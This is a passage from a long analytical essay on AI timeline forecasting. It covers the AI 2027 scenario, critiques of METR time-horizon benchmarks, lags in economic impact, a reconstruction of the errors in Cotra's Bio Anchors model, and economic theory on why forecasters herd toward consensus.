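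The grades also cover only the scenario's predictions for 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, these events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, the calculation without that allowance gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The scenario's most controversial claim is that AI research will speed up sharply once AI does most of it. Nobody can grade that claim yet, and a forecaster who was nearly right about 2025 could still be badly wrong about it.

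### Benchmark hours and working hours

The most serious recent challenge to fast forecasts comes from the futurist Ramez Naam and concerns what a time horizon measures. Naam is hard to dismiss as a habitual skeptic of new technology. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), credits him with predicting the solar and battery booms long before most people understood them.

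Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how AI performs for staff inside OpenAI and Google. Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate its METR time horizon. At 80% success, this estimate is 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times too high at both companies. For the best AI available on 1 September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies real-work horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

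The first of these can be checked against OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks its researchers delegate to AI agents, and The Rundown AI gives the share that agents completed without help. METR finds a time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates as tasks get longer. The lower half of the table shows the result of fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale.

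| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The estimates also fit Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied. At 50% success, however, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on two data points and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so OpenAI's researchers may simply have become better at choosing what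 to delegate.

In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and said that humans remained involved even as some components were being automated. This supports the same conclusion as Naam's evidence but does not confirm the 9-minute figure.

There is a real gap between AI performance on benchmarks and at work, but much of it may come from how task length is measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who works on the project every day would be quicker. If the difference were generally the factor of 5 to 18 that Witkin cites for METR's own engineers, and OpenAI's task lengths reflect how fast its own researchers work, Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about 2 to 7.

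Naam also compares time horizons, the least reliable part of METR's results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong. METR also warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which makes 26.7 hours an unreliable basis for comparison.

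Naam's essay also discusses the criticism that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If one in four tasks fails whatever its length, because the instructions are unclear or no one could do it, then no AI system could reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. METR mostly avoids this problem by using tasks that people have completed. OpenAI's agents do seem to struggle with certain kinds of work, not only with long tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

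A longer 50% time horizon is little comfort to a user who has to check everything. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus had already objected to the excitement over time horizons because 50% is a low bar and nobody had data for 95% or 99%. METR answers such questions by saying that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, all very short. It expects a similar trend at 99% because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together, though they apparently have not done so in OpenAI's real work.

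OpenAI and Google may also be the wrong places to look. Naam considers the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead, and complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR drew on internal evidence to estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

Naam has shown that benchmark hours should not be read as hours of work an AI can be trusted to do alone. Forecasts that treat the two as equal are too fast, and an AI that needs supervision every 15 minutes would be a poor substitute for a researcher. The evidence that AI is improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest is weaker. It depends on the figures for 80% reliability, which could stay low if AI kept failing at a minority of tasks, even while it got much better at everything else.

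### Why impact can lag behind capability

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that many people who aren't worried about AI now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to change the physical world. Cotra asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in a calendar year. Some people expect centuries of progress within months. Others think AI would make research modestly faster, or would only keep it from slowing down. People who agree on what AI will be able to do, and when, can therefore still expect very different futures.

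The history of factory electrification gives the second group some support. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s but did not widely use them until the 1920s. Steam-powered factories drove every machine from one large shaft, so replacing the steam engine with a motor brought little benefit until owners redesigned the building around many small motors. In 1990, the economist Paul David compared this delay to that of computers, which had not yet noticeably raised American productivity. *Understanding AI* extends the comparison to AI and predicts that companies will need years, if not decades, to reorganise.

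According to the same article, the 95% failure rate that sceptics often quote for companies' AI pilot projects comes from a 2025 MIT study and applies only to custom-built tools. Pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time. The custom tools failed largely because they didn't fit the way people worked, as one would expect from David's account of the factories.

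Real jobs are also messier than tests. METR says that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most involve other people and have no score that a computer can calculate. AI performed substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests alone. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving humans with the work in between, which is hard to describe but still essential. By this reasoning, the human work would limit the speed of the whole process, so even automating all the tasks in most office jobs would not produce a sudden change.

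Some goals are hard to verify. Developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for correct answers, to improve AI at mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily check the answers. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR tried to measure this kind of judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that performance on verifiable tasks was still growing exponentially, but that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did and failed to design useful tests. METR's results did not surprise Kapoor, whose essay with Bommasani and Narayanan had already described this gap.

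Weak judgement is a limit on capability, though, and belongs with the capability forecasts. The cause of the delay affects how long it will last. Better AI will help only a little if companies are slow to use it because they must redesign their work, but its effects could spread quickly if they are waiting until they can trust it with an open-ended job. OpenAI's researchers gave mixed evidence on this in interviews that The Rundown AI describes. They criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

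### Productivity, jobs and the problem of revenue

A forecast that AI would have produced a US productivity boom by now would have been wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range over the past two years.

Forecasts about employment are harder to judge. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people never being hired and names AI as a possible cause. But AI was far less capable when the decline started,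 so it is unlikely to explain all of it. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. His forecast runs to 2030, and current figures neither confirm it nor rule it out.

So far, slow forecasts have earned more credibility about the wider economy than about what AI can do. The economic forecasts are supported by a mechanism seen in the history of electric motors and computers, and by a few years of correct predictions. Those years should not count for too much, because "no large effect yet" is another use of the "no change" rule, and productivity statistics would miss an effect that had only just begun.

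AI companies' revenue depends on adoption, yet it grew faster than most forecasters expected, including some who expected fast progress in capability. That growth is hard to explain if organisations are as slow to change as factory owners were with electric motors. Part of the explanation is that a customer can buy AI without redesigning anything. A programmer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, and an employer may pay for it long before knowing whether it helps.

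The small size of AI revenue relative to the world economy explains much of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion a year in revenue by July, which is less than 0.1% of world output of about $111 trillion. Even if customers got three times as much value as they paid for, the gain would be under 0.3% of world output, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. Revenue could double again, and again exceed the cautious forecasts, without visibly changing productivity. Being right that there would be no productivity boom by 2026 therefore doesn't make someone a better judge of how quickly people will buy AI, and fast-growing revenue doesn't show that an economic transformation has begun.

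## How a careful forecast came out decades late

Most survey answers are just dates, so nobody can trace where they went wrong. Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" (usually called Bio Anchors), written in 2019 and 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is easier to examine because she set out each step of the calculation and told readers which steps she trusted least. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. "Transformative" meant software that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

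Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judged Cotra's median forecast to be about twenty years too late. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and many experts still gave similar dates in 2026. But Cotra also predicted how fast computing power and algorithms would improve each year, and researchers have since measured both.

### From brains to a date

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. Some assumed a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. The amount of computation needed to train such a network depends on how long it must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, because longer tasks require more computation for each training example.

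A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) copied out the central figures. The last column shows how quickly Cotra expected better algorithms to halve each requirement.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed in 2020 | Halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during one human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years |
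| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion. Cotra took a weighted average of them. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that every estimate was much too low.

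She then forecast how much computation a developer could afford, multiplying what companies would spend on one training run by the number of operations a dollar would buy. Affordable computation rises each year while better algorithms lower the amount required, and her forecast is the date when the two meet. Someone could pay for the training at that point, so the finished system might come somewhat later.

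Effective compute combines both trends by multiplying the computing power used in training by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Alexander describes transformative AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude beyond that, or about a trillion times more.

### The growth rate

On Alexander's figures, Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. She was close on spending and the price of computing, so in 2020 she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She made a small error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or a factor of three.

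Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six programs, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the best of 2012. The 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also used a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

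She then lengthened the halving times to between two and three and a half years because researchers had worked directly on narrow tests like image recognition but could not yet do the same with transformative AI. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that the adjustment left "massive room for judgment".

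At constant growth, covering twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor, in years. A growth factor of 3.6 gives 12/0.556, or about 22 years, and a factor of 10.7 gives 12/1.029, or about 12 years. The middle rows of the table below correct only Cotra's input for algorithms.

| Assumption about algorithms | Effective compute grows each year by | Years to cover the gap |
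|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adjusted rate (about 1.3 times a year) | 3.6 times | 22 |
| The image study's rate, unadjusted (1.7 times) | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate (3 times) | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Epoch AI's estimate, with computing power corrected too | 10.7 times | 12 |

The cautious adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years. Relying on the image study accounts for about five, and would have even if Cotra had copied its rate exactly. The study's target, matching AlexNet, was old and fairly easy. Alexander reports later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with task difficulty and was faster on hard tasks.

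This arithmetic greatly simplifies the model. Cotra used a whole distribution of requirements, expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large, and limited how far algorithms could improve, so her median was 2052 rather than 2042. Those limits on algorithms now also look too tight. She allowed a hundredfold improvement by 2100 for the two hypotheses that needed the least computation, but algorithms that improve threefold a year would reach that in just over four years. The limits resemble the cost floors that modellers of solar power added by hand.

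The later estimates of algorithmic progress also have problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. One measures the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one comes from the falling prices of AI models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement counts for less because they don't all measure the same thing. But even the slowest implies progress twice as fast as the image study found.

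### How small cautions compound

An error in a growth rate distorts a forecast more than an equally modest-looking error in a starting point, because it compounds. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her own rate of growth, that mistake delays the forecast by less than two years, and the delay never gets longer. By contrast, annual growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 give results that differ by a factor of three after one year and nearly 700 after six.

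Several small errors in growth rates also multiply. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, computing per dollar 1.4 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times, effective compute grows 10.5 times a year and increases by twelve orders of magnitude in just under 12 years. A careful forecaster who lowers each factor by 20% gets growth of 5.4 times a year and a wait of more than 16 years. Any one of these cuts alone would add a little over a year, but together they add nearly five. Although each input looks reasonable, after ten years the forecast of effective compute is too low by a factor of about 800.

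Errors in random directions do less harm than errors in the same direction because they partly cancel. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives the example of multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two. The result is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five if the directions are random, but by a factor of 32 if all five guesses are too low. A forecaster who makes a cautious choice at every step loses this cancelling, which rough estimates depend on.

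### The recalculated date

Alexander reports that the corrected growth figures give AGI in 2030, a date from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which reworked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors. Davidson's model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and it originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox gives a wider gap in growth than Alexander does, with growth of 2.5 times a year in the original model and about 12 times in Epoch AI's data.

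Putting the measured growth into the model moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement that AI systems in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for limits on spending and settled on a mean of 2030, with 2026 as the aggressive case and 2035 as the conservative one.

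Crox calls the second change more debatable and says it accounts for about half of the difference. The 2030 date therefore partly corrects a measured input and partly reflects a new opinion about how close AI already was. The 2030 date hasn't been confirmed. In the aggressive case, AI would have automated every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

### Caution, habit or chance

Cotra's two reasons for assuming slower progress were sensible, and she stated them openly. But there were also reasons to assume faster progress. A commenter on her 2022 update noted that the study she was using, by Hernandez and Brown, had also found faster progress for some transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and for some systems that learn by trial and error.

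This could be read as a habit of choosing the more ordinary assumption, and the report's other errors give that reading some support. It started from too low a figure for computing and left out both longer training runs and AI's help with AI research, all of which made the forecast later. But people who search for the cause of a late forecast will naturally find errors that made it late, and at least one error made this forecast earlier. Cotra assumed that the data needed for training grows more slowly than the size of the model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in step, which under her method means more computing for training and a later date.

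Cotra's overall result was also somewhat unusual for its time. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. Cotra's median was eight years earlier, for AI that might be harder to build. If she was adjusting her forecast toward a respectable consensus, it was still well ahead of the consensus date.

Reasonable caution about the input she had studied least explains most of the record. A single adjustment isn't enough to establish a habit. Her mistake was to respond to uncertainty about algorithmic progress by assuming a slower rate instead of a wider range of rates. If she had given some weight to rates of 1.3, 1.7 and 3 times a year, the simple calculation above would have produced waits of 22, 18 and 13 years, and she would have put much more probability on early dates. That forecast would have been conservative in the sense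 of admitting wide uncertainty, though less conservative in the sense of predicting slow progress.

The error became clear only slowly. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because automating AI research alone might be enough to transform the world. She expected extra investment to speed up algorithmic research. But a reader still had to ask whether she was keeping the old rate of efficiency gains, when others were by then reporting that efficiency doubled every year. Cotra also described "sluggish updating incentives", since a large revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable. She saw pressure in the other direction too, because most of her friends expected AI soon and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long.

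### Who saw the problem

Some critics found weaknesses in the forecast before the results came in. David Roodman objected in April 2020, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, that Cotra was averaging several frameworks that contradicted one another. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs. He was thinking mainly of Moore's Law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, which Cotra got about right, but he mentioned in passing that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest. In 2022, with two more years of data than Cotra, he expected faster algorithmic progress and said the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of distributions.

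In the comments on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the framework and called the report the best thing ever written on the subject. But he argued that the computing requirements should be substantially lower and might fall faster than she projected.

The best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. He argued in 2021 that brains and evolution are no guide to how much computation an artificial system needs, and that researchers would probably find a different approach before the 2050s. He concluded that Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander thinks he was right about the dates but wrong to expect a new approach, because progress has come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* disputes this. Since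 2024, AI systems have improved partly by reasoning for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model did not include.

It is still unsettled whether the biological comparisons were useful. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest nearly cancel, so dropping them barely changes the median. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* responds with a deliberately absurd example, an economist whose growth forecast gives equal weight to the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. The median of that forecast might look sensible, but nobody should trust the method. This objection matters most for the early dates, because the chance of transformative AI by 2031 depends directly on how much weight is given to the hypotheses that require the least compute.

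Many other critics were wrong. They said that Cotra was creating hype, that probabilities are meaningless, or that an imperfect model was a reason to stop worrying (the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy). None of these complaints would have helped anyone find the two inputs that, once corrected, bring her model much closer to later forecasts.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025, in the post that opened the *Contradict my take* thread. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies had held mistaken beliefs, including a median estimate of about 30 years until AGI. He believed that these had controlled funding and "were explicitly publicly promoted at the expense of saner beliefs". He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AGI sooner and thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT came out.

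He said in advance that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 was no excuse, because it made the problem sound less urgent. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who interrupts the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

The documents from before ChatGPT support part of his account. Cotra's median was 2050, and Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, recommended her work to the public. He called it the forecast of transformative AI that he found most informative, though he warned that it needed many uncertain assumptions. He defended it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date. Cotra had been more reserved when she posted the draft, asking readers not to share its main graphs widely because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional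 view".

Other documents are evidence against the claim that a late median controlled Open Philanthropy's spending. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and that this belief was important to giving AI risk such high priority. In 2022 Cotra wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory shift more money to AI risk, but wouldn't in practice, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more and lacked the capacity to find and assess suitable grants. This shows that the median was not limiting total spending, but it doesn't show whether the median affected which projects Open Philanthropy favoured.

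The report also gave substantial probabilities to early dates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists its probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on best guesses and 45% on aggressive ones. Cotra's own estimate was about 15%. If transformative AI arrives by then, a rival who said 50% will have given the correct outcome 3.3 times the probability Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given the correct outcome 1.7 times the probability the rival did. Yudkowsky published few numbers to compare with hers. One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from a half-serious bet and a tweet, and calculated that Yudkowsky would score better than Cotra if AI able to replace humanity came before 2037. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

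The rest of the dispute depends on people's memories. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's views were representative and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that a 30-year median was a fair description of the organisation in 2020, but thought it made little difference to research grants, since people prefer to work on scenarios in which AI comes soon and they can still influence it. He also remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to tell him its view on a question, for fear that the researchers it funded would change their views to match. Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios with earlier dates and greater danger than Yudkowsky described. Neither commenter gave a breakdown of the grants.

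Yudkowsky suspected that researchers had known what their funder wanted to hear. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* made a similar charge against the report itself, saying that any bureaucracy can get a sincere employee to write 169 pages that reach an unshocking conclusion. Nobody in either discussion produced evidence that Open Philanthropy had pressed Cotra for a later date. The report also did not silence everyone who expected AI sooner, and Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent of them, says he built on it. But the first commenter recalled "a ton of deference" to Open Philanthropy's views in some communities, which he attributed more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

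A commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would persuade others to start building AI without persuading them of the danger. The commenter named nobody, and no document in the thread confirms the story. If it is true, published forecasts made informed opinion look more conservative than it was, because some people who expected AI early kept their views private.

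## When reputation rewards staying near the consensus

Forecasters who keep an unusual date to themselves may fear what other people will do with it, like those in the story of the 2018 talk. They may also fear looking foolish. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that a long-term investor overseen by a committee or a bank has to disagree with average opinion, and so looks rash. Success only makes people surer that the investor is rash, and they show little mercy if the investment does badly in the short run, which is very likely. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

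### Being wrong together

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why sensible managers who care about their reputation in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. The explanation assumes that skilled people tend to see the same evidence, while unskilled people are each misled in their own way. An employer can therefore blame bad luck when two managers make the same mistake, because the same evidence could have fooled two skilled people, but bad judgement is the more likely cause when one manager is wrong alone.

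Suppose that half of all analysts are skilled, and that two analysts each predict whether a market will rise. Skilled analysts see the same evidence, so they are always right or wrong together. Unskilled analysts guess, and are right half the time. An employer starts by giving each analyst a 50% chance of being skilled, then uses Bayes' rule to update that chance once the result is known.

| Result for one analyst | Chance of being skilled, if skilled analysts are right 80% of the time | The same, if they are right 70% of the time |
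|---|---|---|
| Right, like the other analyst | 65% | 64% |
| Right alone | 53% | 47% |
| Wrong, like the other analyst | 46% | 53% |
| Wrong alone | 13% | 20% |

In the last column Keynes's remark is literally true, since an analyst who is wrong along with others ends up with a better reputation than one who is right alone. In this example, that happens whenever skilled analysts are right less than 75% of the time. Conventional failure is therefore safest on questions that even good forecasters often get wrong. But this protection depends on skilled analysts making the same mistakes, and an analyst would gain nothing from being wrong along with others if those mistakes were unrelated.

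The table also assumes that both analysts report what they think. An analyst who speaks second can agree with the first, and if everyone expects that, the agreement isn't evidence of the second analyst's skill.

### The pull toward the consensus

Concern for reputation can give a forecaster a reason to stay near the consensus even when there is nobody to copy. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed this with a simple model in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), and later extended the model with Iván Marinovic in a handbook chapter.

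Suppose the public expects some event in 2050, and one forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 2030. That evidence could be only her own interpretation of public data. In the model, the consensus and the private evidence each have a precision, defined as one divided by the variance, so a more reliable source has a higher precision. Her honest forecast is the average of the two dates, weighted by precision, which is 2040 if both sources are equally precise.

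Her audience also knows that the consensus is 2050, so if she says 2040 and they believe she is honest, they can deduce that her private evidence pointed to 2030. When the event happens, they will judge her skill by how close that evidence was to the actual date, since better forecasters have better evidence. But her own best guess is 2040, so she expects evidence for 2030 to look ten years too early. She would seem most skilful if people thought her evidence had pointed to 2040. An honest forecaster with that evidence would average 2040 with 2050 and say 2045, so she says 2045 instead of 2040.

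More generally, let w be the weight the private evidence should get, which is its precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. The honest forecast lies a fraction w of the way from the consensus to the private evidence, and the forecast that maximises her reputation lies only w² of the way. Here w is 1/2, so she moves a quarter of the distance instead of half.

Shading her forecast toward the consensus makes it only slightly less accurate. If the consensus and her evidence each have a standard deviation of 20 years, saying 2045 instead of 2040 raises the expected squared error of her forecast from 200 to 225, but lowers the expected squared error of the evidence people infer from it from 300 to 200.

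The distortion, though, is at most a quarter of the gap between the private evidence and the consensus. That is five years in this case, too little to turn private evidence for 2030 into a public forecast of 2050. The distortion is largest when the private evidence and the consensus are equally precise. A forecaster with far better evidence than the public has little reason to hide it, and one with very weak evidence would honestly forecast a date close to 2050 anyway.

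Shading can also make forecasts earlier. A forecaster whose evidence points to 2070 and whose honest forecast is 2060 would shade it to 2055. Shading therefore makes forecasts later on average only if most forecasters' private evidence points to earlier dates than the public expects.

If people judge forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Shading a forecast toward the consensus helps their reputation only when people try to work out how good the evidence behind it was.

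### What a suspicious audience can learn

People who know about shading will again deduce from a forecast of 2045 that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 2030, so 2045 no longer improves her reputation and she moves to 2047.5. Once they allow for that, she moves to 2048.75, and so on toward 2050. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if forecasters care only about this kind of reputation, there is no equilibrium in which their forecasts reveal everything they know.

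Forecasters can still credibly give a rougher message. In the simplest equilibrium, they say only whether their evidence points to an earlier or a later date than the consensus. With standard deviations of 20 years, people should take "earlier" to mean about 2039 and "later" to mean about 2061. Forecasters whose honest dates are 2025 and 2049 would both say "earlier". These forecasts are right on average, but they reduce squared error only about 64% as much as the honest dates would. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, note the paradox that wanting to look like a good forecaster makes a person a poor one. They mention a report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen, who presumably had no such reputation to protect, had forecast the economy surprisingly well.

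Forecasters' shading of their forecasts toward the consensus can persist if the audience is naive, or if forecasters also care about something besides reputation, such as accuracy. Readers who understood the forecasters' incentives could then correct for the shading, but others would overestimate how much experts agree with the consensus.

A panel's average forecast can be too close to the old consensus even when everyone is honest. Suppose the consensus is 2050, and nine forecasters each have independent evidence that is as precise as the consensus and points on average to 2030. Each forecaster gives equal weight to the consensus and their own evidence, so their average forecast is 2040. Pooling all the evidence would count the consensus only once, alongside the nine other pieces of evidence, and give 2032. The gap is smaller if the forecasters share the same errors, but a cautious average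 does not by itself show that anyone is shading their forecast toward the consensus.

### When attention pays better

Some forecasters gain more by standing out. The *Wall Street Journal* has typically written up the most accurate economist in its twice-yearly survey and given the runner-up much less attention. In a winner-take-all contest, a forecaster who agrees with everyone else has to share the credit for being right.

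In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, a forecaster's expected prize is the chance of being exactly right divided by the number of rivals who would be right too. If everyone else is honest, a forecaster whose honest date is 2040 can name a slightly earlier one and barely reduce the chance of being right, since that chance peaks at 2040. Fewer rivals choose dates further from the 2050 consensus, so the move raises the expected prize. When all the forecasters reason this way, and private evidence is as precise as the consensus, they give their private evidence 62% of the weight instead of 50%, and this forecaster says about 2038.

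The table compares the three forecasts when the consensus is 2050 and the private evidence points to 2030. The reputation column assumes that people believe the forecaster is honest.

| Precision of the private evidence | To protect a reputation | Honest forecast | To win a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the consensus's | 2049 | 2045 | 2041 |
| Equal to the consensus's | 2045 | 2040 | 2038 |
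| Three times the consensus's | 2039 | 2035 | 2034 |

Exaggeration need not mislead a reader who knows how the contest works, because that reader can deduce the forecaster's private evidence from the forecast. This isn't possible when forecasters say only "earlier" or "later". Marinovic and colleagues therefore suggest that judging forecasters purely on their ranking may produce more informative forecasts.

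Forecasters who know their own ability have another reason to be bold. Those with better evidence give it more weight, so their honest forecasts tend to lie further from the consensus, which means a bold forecast can be a sign of talent. The argument for shading forecasts toward the consensus assumes that forecasters know no more about their own talent than the audience does, which is more realistic for beginners than for veterans. The theory therefore predicts caution early in a career and boldness later.

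### What economic forecasters do

Research on stock market analysts partly supports this prediction. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, when equally accurate, over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. Employers seem to have punished boldness itself, though the inexperienced analysts who made bold forecasts may have had other faults that their accuracy didn't reveal.

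Career pressure can push forecasts away from the consensus in a direction that suits the employer. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage house, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus did better. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, when analysts covered shares that their employer was helping to sell.

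Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* used two decades of named macroeconomic forecasts from *Business Week* and found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, Lamont had worked for a forecasting firm for two years and believed that such firms pay forecasters for their reputation. The change with age fits the theory, but the loss of accuracy suggests that young forecasters' shading toward the consensus isn't the whole explanation, because older forecasters who merely stopped shading should have become more accurate. They were probably exaggerating, or their evidence had got worse.

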